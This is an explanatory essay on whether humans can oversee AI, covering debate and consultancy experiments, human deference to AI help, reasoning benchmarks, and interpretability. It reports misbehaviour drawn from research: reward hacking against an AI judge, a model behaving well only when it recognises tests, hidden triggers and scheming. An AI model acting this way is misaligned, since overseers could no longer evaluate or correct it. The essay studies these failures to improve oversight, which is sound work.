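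Experiments with AI debaters have had mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes training a language model on maths problems with another language model as the judge. Without debate, accuracy peaked early and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. Debate reduced this problem. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with prover-estimator debate on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

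## How people judge when debaters, colleagues or AI assistants help

Debate can narrow a long argument to one small step, but somebody still has to judge that step. Most experiments with human judges run a simpler test of whether people who read a debate choose the right answer more often than people who don't.

The early experiments used reading comprehension. Parrish and colleagues (2022) asked people hard questions about long texts and showed them short arguments for competing answers. The arguments didn't make people more accurate, whether the debate had one turn or two.

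Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with a different design. The debaters had read the text, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer that is wrong half the time. Judges chose correctly after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the errors in these consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent would have had a reason to quote it.

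Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the text nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the opposite effect in consultancies, where judges agreed more often with more skilled consultants and so made more mistakes.

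Both successes depended on a text that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't, so the debaters could supply facts the judges lacked. This is good evidence that debate can give a judge missing information, but weak evidence that it helps a judge who has all the facts and can't work out how they relate. In later experiments with AI judges, debate without a hidden text didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

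### Debates with nothing hidden

Two newer studies gave human judges debates about factual claims, with no text hidden from the judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points after a debate and fell by 1.3 after a consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for people who started with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7 for sceptics, who most needed correcting.

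*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 people in total, on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, rated their confidence, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. About half the participants started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

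Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The rise is statistically significant, but the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. If that was partly bad luck, some of the rise would have happened anyway when people answered again. The roughly nine-point difference between the final scores could easily be chance with around 100 people per experiment.

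Carro and colleagues also describe their task as structurally simple. It required few steps of reasoning and was hard because people didn't know the subject. So the judges again lacked facts, even though the debaters had no text that the judges couldn't see. None of these experiments varied how many interacting things a judge had to relate, so they can't show whether debate helps with the relational limit.

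### Adding colleagues

An organisation could also ask several people to judge the same debate. When Carro and colleagues combined judgements into majority votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving confident judges more weight worked best of the methods they tried, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. In groups that discussed the debate after reading it, the discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

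One possible danger of discussion is that judges in the minority give up right answers, and this showed more clearly in panels of AI judges. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time and judges in the majority 5.1%. When the panels didn't need a consensus, minority judges with the right answer gave it up more often than minority judges with the wrong answer corrected it.

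Voting works because people make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 65% of the time. But if a question involves more interacting variables than any of the judges can relate, and each has to guess, the majority vote is also a guess. It can be worse than a guess if the judges all leave out the same feature, because they will agree on the same wrong answer and their agreement will look like evidence that it is right.

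### Giving each person a piece

Factored cognition means dividing a hard problem among helpers who each see only a small part. The research non-profit Ought ran some of the first trials with people. In one, participants checked arguments about film reviews, each seeing only one step and not the review itself. They could spot some false arguments by noticing an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. One likely reason is that they had to guess at context they couldn't see.

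The same difficulty affects plans for supervising AI research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that most oversight methods assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. One subtask it describes is deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether a different model is scheming. Experts may well disagree, and a wrong answer could invalidate every safety assessment that relies on the experiment. Splitting the task still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is the case in this kind of research.

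Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested a version in which an AI system divides the question. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, on topics such as unsafe plans, deceptive AI behaviour and factual accuracy. One kind of help came from a Gemini model, which split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Another came from a Claude Sonnet model, which offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. A vote among three people decided each answer.

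| Help | Right overall, without and with help | AI model compared | Right when that model was wrong, without and with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 62.5%, 61.7% | Sonnet | 36.7%, 20.6% |
| Subtasks | 62.5%, 64.5% | Gemini | 36.2%, 21.8% |

The overall figures differ little, but the last column shows a problem for oversight. Sonnet working alone got about 347 of every 1,000 questions wrong. People without help would have corrected about 127 of those errors, while people who saw the candidate answers would have corrected about 71. Help made people more accurate mainly on questions the AI already got right.

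Shi and colleagues didn't establish that people were randomly assigned to the different kinds of help, so some of the difference could come from who was in each group. But the detailed results suggest that people deferred to the AI. On one set of questions about AI deception, the model's top answer was sometimes wrong while another answer on its list was right. In those cases, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see which answer was the model's top one.

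The subtask method is also a poor test of whether people can solve the subtasks themselves. On questions about cultural knowledge, the AI filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found a more basic problem with handing over subtasks. Doing so helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks were to work out what a conversation was about, and none was to check whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Deception often shows up only in how two statements fit together, or how a statement fits with what the speaker knows, so putting the two in different subtasks removes the evidence.

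### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

Capacity is only one of the reasons why human judgement can fail. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, list five weak points in how people supervise AI:

- People's judgements are biased and change with the context.
- People disagree about values.
- People have limited attention and can only review so much.
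- People have a limited ability to reason about counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if something had been different.
- People struggle to verify work that goes beyond their own expertise.

Difficulty with counterfactuals comes closest to a relational limit, because understanding a computation means being able to answer counterfactual questions about it. But people can also fail at these questions for simpler reasons, such as not thinking of the relevant change.

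Limited attention, by contrast, is mostly a problem of how much there is to review, so extra reviewers can help. It can also affect a single judgement if people leave out variables to save effort. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop outline by some of the same researchers, mentions a habit of this kind, which is to stop searching once an answer seems good enough.

Limited expertise overlaps with the relational limit because experts have chunks that novices lack. Training people or hiring experts can help, at least with familiar material. The other two bottlenecks have little to do with capacity. For example, people who disagree about what a model should refuse would still disagree if they could relate 20 variables at once.

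AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* treats limited attention, biases and reasoning flaws as sources of systematic error in training. Systematic errors are worse than random ones because they don't average out over many judgements, and an AI system can learn to exploit them. For instance, if judges consistently ignored the fourth interacting factor, training could reward answers that are wrong only because of that factor.

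### Measuring whether a judge knows when they are wrong

A judge who can't relate all the variables is less dangerous if they notice that they can't. Researchers could measure this with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. In a debate, each sub-claim could be a separate trial in which the judge says whether it is true and how confident they are.

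The judge's ability to tell true claims from false ones is

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of true claims they accept and $F$ is the share of false claims they accept. The function $z$ converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A judge who can't tell the difference has a $d'$ of 0.

Suppose one judge accepts 84% of true claims and 16% of false ones, and another accepts 98% of true claims and 50% of false ones. Both have a $d'$ of about 2, so they are about equally good at telling true claims from false ones, but the second is much more trusting. If half the claims are true, the first judge is right 84% of the time and the second 74%. Someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the second judge understood less, but that judge may only need a higher standard for accepting claims.

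A related measure, meta-$d'$, describes how well a judge's confidence separates their correct judgements from their mistakes, on the same scale as $d'$. Dividing meta-$d'$ by $d'$ gives a ratio near 1 when a judge's confidence reflects nearly all the information they used to make the judgement, and near 0 when their confidence is unrelated to whether they are right.

Well-calibrated confidence doesn't necessarily help identify mistakes. Calibration means that people who report 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A judge who is right 57% of the time and always reports 57% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Shi and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to decide, question by question, whether to trust the person or the AI. Rescaling the confidence scores improved their calibration but didn't necessarily make the scores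 more useful for identifying errors.

In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people's confidence was moderately informative about whether they were right. People who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Only 27.6% of the judgements had confidence of at least 85, and a quarter of those were still wrong. Consultancy was more worrying because it raised confidence without raising accuracy.

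The same measurements could help locate a relational limit. If researchers sorted sub-claims by how many interacting factors each involved, they could see where $d'$ starts to fall and whether confidence falls with it. In the 2005 bar-graph experiment, accuracy and confidence fell together, which is reassuring, but those participants had no debater trying to persuade them that everything made sense.

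### Whether an assistant can do the combining

If a person can't relate six features, an AI assistant might do it and report the result. This only works if the assistant can relate that many features, and some models have had trouble doing so too.

Lukas Fesser, Ada Fang and colleagues tested three models on a set of puzzles called REL, described in *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026). They define relational complexity as the smallest number of independent sources of variation that a solver must represent at once to carry out a reasoning step. They define operand complexity as how hard it is to work out each item being related. Comparing two molecules' formulas and finding their largest shared structure both involve relating two things, but finding the shared structure is much harder.

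The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2. In the mathematical puzzles, they had to work out the rule behind a grid of numbers and pick the missing number from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The models were almost perfect when every number was the same or each was a fixed amount more than the last, even on 30-by-30 grids.

Three-dimensional grid puzzles separate complexity from size most clearly, because the number of values that determine the missing one stays the same when the grid gets bigger.

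| How to find the missing number | Values it depends on | Accuracy, small grids | Accuracy, large grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same four earlier numbers | 4 | 56–64% | 77–87% |
| Add the same five earlier numbers | 5 | 41–50% | 53–64% |
| Add all the neighbours and take the remainder after dividing by 7 | 6 | About 12% | About 12% |

On small grids, accuracy fell as the number of values rose. Larger grids made the puzzles easier for the first two rules, so size wasn't the obstacle. They probably helped because they contained more examples of the rule. The last rule is a less clean comparison because taking a remainder both adds a sixth value and makes the rule harder to discover.

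REL doesn't always count complexity the way Halford and colleagues do. In one puzzle, the last number in each row is the sum of the others, with the signs reversed in some columns. For example, if two rows are 5, 2, 3 and 9, 4, 5, the last number is the first minus the second, so a row that starts 7, 1 ends in 6. REL gives this puzzle a complexity equal to the length of the row. But someone who knows the signs can keep a running total, which relates only three numbers at a time however long the row is.

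Finding the signs is harder. A row of nine numbers has eight signs, which can combine in $2^8=256$ ways, and changing one sign affects what the others have to be. Only GPT-5.2 did better than chance on grids of this size, scoring 21%. This is stronger evidence that models struggle to discover a relation than that they struggle to apply one. An assistant that can write and run a program could quickly test all 256 combinations without relating eight signs at once.

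The biology puzzles have a different weakness. Models had to identify every species in which the same genetic pattern had evolved independently, and an answer counted as correct only if it named the whole set exactly. Average accuracy fell from 35% with four such species to 1% with 25. But a model that judged each species independently, and was right 77% of the time, would get all four right about 35% of the time and all 25 right about 0.1% of the time. The fall could therefore happen even if the models judged every species separately.

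Some simple remedies did little. Letting the models write longer reasoning, up to about 16,000 tokens, typically raised accuracy by two or three percentage points on the two number puzzles where the team tried it. A standard software toolkit for handling molecules didn't fix the poor performance on a chemistry task either.

*New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks* (John, 2026) quotes Fesser as saying that the models fail "in a very predictable way". If so, an organisation could generate new puzzles of this kind to find out where its own assistant becomes unreliable. The published percentages are less useful because newer models have since replaced all three, so the organisation can't use them to tell whether a current assistant would fail at four variables, at 40, or not at all.

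### Finding the right item and misreading it

An AI model can also have the information it needs and fail to use it. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) gave 15 language models a standard memory test called N-back. The model sees a sequence of letters and says whether each one matches the letter $N$ places earlier. In a 2-back test, the second R in "R, T, R" is a match.

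People get worse at this as $N$ grows, and so did the models, even though the whole sequence stayed in their input. The models' median $d'$ fell from 2.57 at $N=1$ to 0.52 at $N=6$. At $N=2$, they wrongly accepted 79% of letters that matched a letter one place away from the correct position, but only 4% of other non-matches.

Gong looked for the cause inside the models. When a model missed a true match, the attention heads that mattered most for the task usually attended to the right earlier letter. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could also tell almost perfectly whether a repeated letter was in the right place, even on many trials where the model answered wrongly.

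Focusing attention more sharply barely helped. Partly erasing the identity of the other letters improved performance in 42 of 43 tests, by a median of 0.60 in $d'$. Those letters had been interfering with the answer. This resembles Oberauer's finding that people remember the words on a list but confuse which word goes where.

This is a limit on memory or interference and doesn't show a limit on relational complexity, because the model has to relate the current letter, one earlier letter and an answer whatever the value of $N$. The models were old and small (at most 14 billion parameters), so the exact scores don't carry over to current assistants. But the mechanism matters for an overseer, because an assistant could quote every relevant fact correctly, and even have an internal signal that tracks the right answer, and still give the wrong verdict.

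### Checking a combined verdict

Suppose an assistant reports that the refusal model will refuse a request because of how its six features combine. The overseer can check the features one at a time, for example whether the request mentions a weapon. But these checks don't show whether the features combine as the assistant says, or whether the assistant left out a seventh.

Combining evidence also requires knowing how the pieces depend on one another. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that treating related research findings as independent makes a safety assessment overconfident. If ten findings all relied on the same faulty test, an assistant that counted them as ten separate reasons would be far too sure of its conclusion. A person could agree with each finding and still miss the problem unless they asked where the findings came from and what they shared.

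*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses a person checking a single model's answer, and separates two ways a check can fail. A check that the person carries out properly may still pass a false claim, or the person may carry it out wrongly. Suppose each check has a 10% chance of the first failure and a 20% chance of the second (the numbers are invented). If every botched check lets the claim through, a false claim passes

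$$0.2+0.8\times0.1=0.28$$

of the time. Two independent checks would reduce this to about 8%. But if the person goes wrong because they can't relate the variables, they will probably go wrong in the same way the second time, and repeating the check will gain very little.

A more useful check is for the overseer to have the assistant predict what the model will do on new requests, then run the model and compare. The only relational reasoning this requires is matching each prediction with its result. The overseer can also choose the requests, so the assistant can't pick only those that suit its explanation. If the explanation is wrong for 5% of requests, 60 random tests have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one error.

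The order in which people see information may also matter. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment where people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. They also suggest asking for the person's own judgement before showing any advice. Both ideas could preserve some of the corrections that people lost in Shi and colleagues' experiments, but neither makes it easier to relate six features.

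Random tests are also bad at finding rare failures. If a hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour in one in 1,000 requests, 60 random tests will miss it about 94% of the time. The overseer would have to guess which combinations to try, or ask the assistant to search for them. If they asked the assistant, they would again depend on it to find an interaction they couldn't see themselves.

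## Whether useful understanding needs small pieces

An overseer who has to guess which combination of features triggers a rare failure is in much the same position as someone trying to open a safe by trial and error. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. There are $100^{10}$ combinations, so a blind search would take about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a person can set the dials one at a time, and the search takes about 500 attempts on average.

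Whether the safe opens depends on all ten dials jointly, with or without clicks. The clicks help because they give separate information about each dial. According to premise 3, some safety-relevant facts about models are like the safe without clicks, and no mix of steps, chunks and tools gives overseers what they need. Looking inside a model might provide information like the clicks, but only if the inside divides into parts that researchers can study separately.

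### When researchers can study parts separately

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through aggregates, such as averages.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, but thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The building has three rooms with eight cubicles in total, and each cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, although the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Predicting the later changes between rooms takes only three thermometers, one per room, because only a room's average temperature matters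 to the other rooms.

We can understand parts separately only if most influence stays inside each part and a short summary can describe whatever crosses between them accurately enough for the question. Simon says that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, and that the fraction shrinks as we demand a better approximation. He still thought such systems were common in nature.

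He explained this with a story about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and it falls to pieces whenever a phone call interrupts him. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and so on, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. Evolution should therefore favour systems made of stable units.

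This argument doesn't carry over well to language models, because training adjusts all of a model's weights together and a half-trained model stays intact when training pauses. Models may still be nearly decomposable, but researchers have to measure this rather than assume it.

One obstacle is that a language model's layers all read from and add to a shared set of numbers for each token, so an early part can affect any later one. Simon faced a similar problem in economics. Most prices depend heavily on only a few others, but he had to make an exception for consumption, which interacts strongly with most of the economy.

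Another obstacle is nonlinearity, which the blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) describes as a problem for Simon's view. A poor path for heat in the building always carries little heat, but a weak influence in a model can have a large effect if it pushes a feature past its threshold. Suppose a feature becomes active when its inputs total more than 10, its own group usually contributes either 5 or 15, and the rest of the model contributes 0.2. A researcher who ignored the 0.2 would be right in almost every test. But if an unusual prompt made the group contribute 9.9, the 0.2 would activate the feature.

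### The case for working from the top down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should mostly stop trying to understand models by building up from neurons and circuits. They describe models as complex systems with countless weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't track every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behaviour by measuring what every neuron contributed. Hendrycks and Hiscott would start instead from patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can strengthen or suppress, for example to make a model more honest. In support, they note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers.

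They also list methods that have disappointed. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model, barely changed when researchers randomized some of the model's layers. A DeepMind team spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, but those neurons did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for extracting features, detected harmful intent less well than a simple baseline.

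This record is a good reason to doubt particular methods, but weaker evidence that models don't divide into parts. Weather forecasting relies on decomposition. Forecasting programs typically divide the atmosphere into boxes, describe each box with a few numbers such as temperature and pressure, and calculate how neighbouring boxes affect each other. They can ignore individual molecules because those few numbers summarise them well enough, which is Simon's condition about aggregates. Working from the top down changes the size of the pieces, but it still needs pieces that a short summary can describe.

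Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases is harder to answer. They say that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers, and that a compressed explanation loses these cases. Risks often arise in such cases. But the same argument counts against their own proposal, because a single pattern for honesty is a very compressed description of everything a model does when it tells the truth.

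They also argue that a paragraph of under a kilobyte seems unlikely to capture the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights fill terabytes. If a paragraph could do that, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model.

### How long a completely faithful explanation has to be

Suzuki and Wang (2026) formalize this intuition in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. They prove that four things can't all be true: the environment is complex, the AI performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and people can interpret that explanation. They assume only that an interpretable explanation has to be short, without trying to define interpretability, and show that the other three conditions together rule out a short explanation.

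A completely faithful explanation, in their sense, lets a fixed program calculate the probability of any response as precisely as anyone likes. Measured in bits, their inequality is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 Q(Y\mid X)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[L|e_X|+2\log_2(L|e_X|+1)\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[C(Y\mid X)\right]+c.$$

Here $X$ is a request, $Y$ is a correct response, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over requests and responses. $Q(Y\mid X)$ is the probability the model gives that response, so the first term is the model's prediction error. It is zero for a model that is always certain of the correct response, and 10 bits for one that gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024. $|e_X|$ is the number of characters in the explanation of how the model handles the request, and $L$ is the maximum number of bits per character, which is 7 for plain English text.

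The term on the right, $C(Y\mid X)$, is the length of the shortest program that produces the response from the request, known as the conditional Kolmogorov complexity. The constant $c$ doesn't depend on the model, so it matters little when the other quantities are large.

The proof works by building a program. Someone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the probability the model assigns to each response, then give likely responses short codes and unlikely ones long codes. The code for the correct response is then about as many bits long as the prediction error. The explanation and this code together reproduce the correct response, so their combined length can't be much less than the length of the shortest program that produces it.

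For example, suppose a model is asked for the phone numbers of a million named people, and the numbers have seven digits and follow no pattern. The shortest program has to contain about 23 million bits. A model that recites every number with certainty has no prediction error, so the explanation has to supply nearly all of those bits. At 7 bits per character, that takes at least 3.3 million characters.

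If the response were a million fresh coin tosses, the shortest program would usually be long too, but no model could predict the tosses. The prediction error would then account for the whole right-hand side, and the explanation could be short. Suzuki and Wang point out that, for this reason, a bound based only on how unpredictable the responses are would not constrain the length of explanations. Their theorem matters when a model has learned a lot of detail that doesn't reduce to a simple rule.

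The phone list also shows why the theorem doesn't establish premise 3. The explanation is very long, but each entry relates only a name and a number. The odd-number refusal rule fits in a sentence but relates seven variables. The theorem constrains only the length of an explanation, not how many variables each step relates, so a long explanation could still consist entirely of small steps.

The theorem also never requires the explanation of a single response to be much longer than the response itself. A program can contain the response it has to print, so the response's complexity can exceed its length by at most a constant. An explanation of the whole model will usually have to be much longer, because it has to cover every request.

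Suzuki and Wang assume that people can't interpret an excessively long explanation, whatever it contains. If an explanation is long only because it repeats a pattern, a short program could generate it, and the theorem also rules out such a program. To illustrate how little people can read, they treat a model's published weights as a completely faithful explanation. A person reading nonstop takes in about 4 billion bits a year. A small model with 7 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, has 28 billion bits, so reading them would take about seven years.

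People can use a phone directory without reading all of it, because they can look up one entry and ignore the rest. An overseer can do the same with a model only if other parts of the model couldn't change the answer. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts that matter for a particular use. Their theorem doesn't cover how much shorter an explanation can be if it only has to be approximately right, and they leave that question for later work.

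### Complete understanding or enough for the task

Researchers disagree about how much of a model they should try to explain. Leo Gao, the first author of the work on weight-sparse models, defends trying to understand models fully in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. A debugger shows the programmer all at once which assumptions were wrong. Gao expects full understanding to matter most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model might be scheming.

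His other reason is that future systems will probably be very different from current ones. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better idea of when it will stop working. He thinks many less ambitious methods will definitely break at some point.

Gao says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of understanding, so researchers have to use weaker tests, where he sees progress. A well-known 2022 circuit for a simple behaviour had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. The circuits in his team's sparse models explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the team trained new models that were easier to interpret. Gao also accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

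A commenter on Gao's post objects that models absorb more detail from the world than any person can hold in mind. Gao could reply that a person needs only the details relevant to one question. The commenter answers that, to be certain, the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates their conclusion. This is hard in practice because in some models, when researchers switch off one part, another takes over its function.

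Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has instead moved away from seeking complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they say they were disappointed by progress towards such explanations, including their own. They now choose a practical problem that resembles one they expect with future models, try the simplest methods, and measure whether these work.

Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to calculate a pattern of activity associated with being tested, then subtracted that pattern while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of how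 the model recognised tests.

This is good evidence that we can learn some useful facts about a model without taking it apart. It is weaker evidence that the 8% figure is accurate. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher. The true rate could also be lower if the subtraction disturbed the model in other ways, and the DeepMind team calls ruling this out a core difficulty. Gao's point is roughly that a fuller explanation of the model would help here.

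The disagreement is partly about where to put effort. Nanda's team claims that most additional researchers would achieve more with practical problems, but not that the ambitious work is useless or should stop. Its own work on sparse autoencoders influenced this view. The team had predicted that a classifier built from interpretable features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this prediction was mostly wrong.

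### Building insights from small thoughts

Some plans for oversight depend much more on small pieces. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, has also proposed capability amplification. In this scheme, a person answers a hard question with help from many copies of an AI assistant, each of which works briefly on a small sub-question. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate the whole group, replace the old copies with it, and repeat. The hope is that the group becomes more capable with each round and stays as trustworthy as its members.

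Eliezer Yudkowsky responded in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes some of Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky couldn't see any concrete version of the scheme in which all its parts would work at once. Among other things, he doubted whether people can assemble every insight from small, separate thoughts. Someone who deeply understands a subject has usually spent years on it, and a group of any size may never reach that understanding if each helper thinks for only a short time.

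He also doubts that the helpers' good intentions would carry over to the group. He draws on the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside can't use that understanding to order the food they like. Similarly, a group of helpers might produce an answer that none of them understands, so none of them could make sure it served the right purpose.

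Christiano broadly holds that helpers don't have to think the way an expert does. They can write down partial results, ask each other for explanations, and argue explicitly for conclusions that an expert would reach by intuition. He also thinks that if every helper tries to keep people informed and in control, the group may stay trustworthy even though no single helper understands the whole answer.

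Small steps are enough to carry out any program. Computers do everything through tiny operations, so a large enough group of people could do the same by following instructions. But the group would only trace the program, like the person in the Chinese room, and somebody would have to write the instructions.

The relational limit doesn't settle this dispute, because it applies to experts too. If nobody can relate more than about four variables in one step, every insight must have come through steps and chunks that fit within that limit. Experts have the advantage of a large stock of chunks, which a helper working for 15 minutes has no time to learn. In Ought's trials, people struggled to judge single steps without the surrounding context. This fits Yudkowsky's doubt, but the trials tested only a few ways of dividing up a problem.

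### Learning from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn a new chunk from an AI system before anyone has described what it contains. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and became much better than any person.

The published version of their work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes how they searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that might represent concepts. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI system and it contained information missing from human games. They then chose chess positions that illustrated each concept and paired them with AlphaZero's solutions.

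Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve such positions before and after studying AlphaZero's solutions. All four improved. With only four players, this could be luck. If studying made no difference and each player was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would improve one time in 16. Some of the gain may also have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle.

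The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, as chess players usually do, without needing a circuit diagram or even a name for each concept. An overseer might similarly learn to recognise a kind of bad behaviour from many examples that share something in the model's internals, without knowing how the model produces it.

However, Schut and colleagues kept only the concepts that they could teach to another AI system, so their result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people couldn't learn. Their students had also spent decades learning chess, and nobody has comparable experience with the internals of language models. Finding the right move is easier than explaining when a concept stops applying, and an overseer would often need to know when it does.

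### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematicians can rely on arguments too long for anyone to follow by having computers check them. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The theorem lists all of these groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In 24 days, dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff translated it into a form a computer could check. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

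A proof checker is a program that confirms that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof consists entirely of small steps, but only the checker has to go through them. People have to trust the checker and understand the statement being proved, including its definitions. The relational limit still applies to that statement. If it contained six interacting conditions, readers could have trouble telling whether it was the one they wanted proved, and a valid proof of the wrong statement would not help them.

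Proof checkers can't yet certify that a model is safe, mainly because "this model is safe" isn't an exact statement. To make it exact, someone would have to define which responses are harmful, which requests count, and how to treat several harmless responses that add up to something dangerous. A statement such as "no response to a request of up to 100 tokens contains any of these 50 words" is exact, but a model could satisfy it and still explain how to build a weapon.

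A program that searches the refusal model's 64-row table can prove exact statements about features, for example that the model always refuses when the weapon and instructions features are both active. But such a proof doesn't show that the weapon feature is active whenever a real request mentions a weapon, and no formal definition covers all the ways people can mention one.

Even with an exact statement, someone would have to find a proof. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{500}$ possible requests of exactly 100 tokens, too many for any computer to try. A proof would have to rely on some regularity in how the model works, and a model that handles many cases as exceptions may not have a suitable regularity.

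### What overseers need for different tasks

Whether premise 3 is true depends on what overseers want to do with their understanding. Predicting how a model will usually behave requires the least understanding. It takes only a pattern that holds in most cases, and experience with the model's outputs may be enough to find one. This approach fails for the odd-number refusal rule, because anyone who ignores even one feature can only guess whether the model will refuse. Overseers can at least discover the failure by testing their predictions.

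Finding a fault requires only one confirmed case. The DeepMind team describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal practised finding it. In a companion piece, Google DeepMind recommends "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", because interpretability is good at suggesting explanations but weak on completeness and precision. Suppose a model inserts a security flaw into code, and investigators want to know whether it was scheming or confused. Most features have fixed values in a single incident, so they don't add to relational complexity. The investigators can change a few suspected causes and see what happens, which is far easier than explaining how the model would behave in general.

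People can intervene on a model without knowing why a change works, as long as they can reliably measure what it does, including its side effects. For example, switching off the "medication safety deflection" neurons reduced harmful answers, even though their label suggested it would increase them. But a change's effects may depend on context, and nobody can check every context. Someone who tests a change only on questions about medicine may not notice that it makes the model less careful about weapons.

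Assurance is the hardest because it is a claim about every case that matters, including untested ones. An explanation that covers 99% of a model's behaviour could leave out a hidden trigger. A set of explanations, each for one kind of request, could solve this only if someone can show that together they cover every kind and can tell which one applies to a new request. Premise 3 and the commenter's objection to Gao are both strongest here. A checked proof could provide assurance without one person grasping everything, but no such proof exists for any broad claim about a model's safety.

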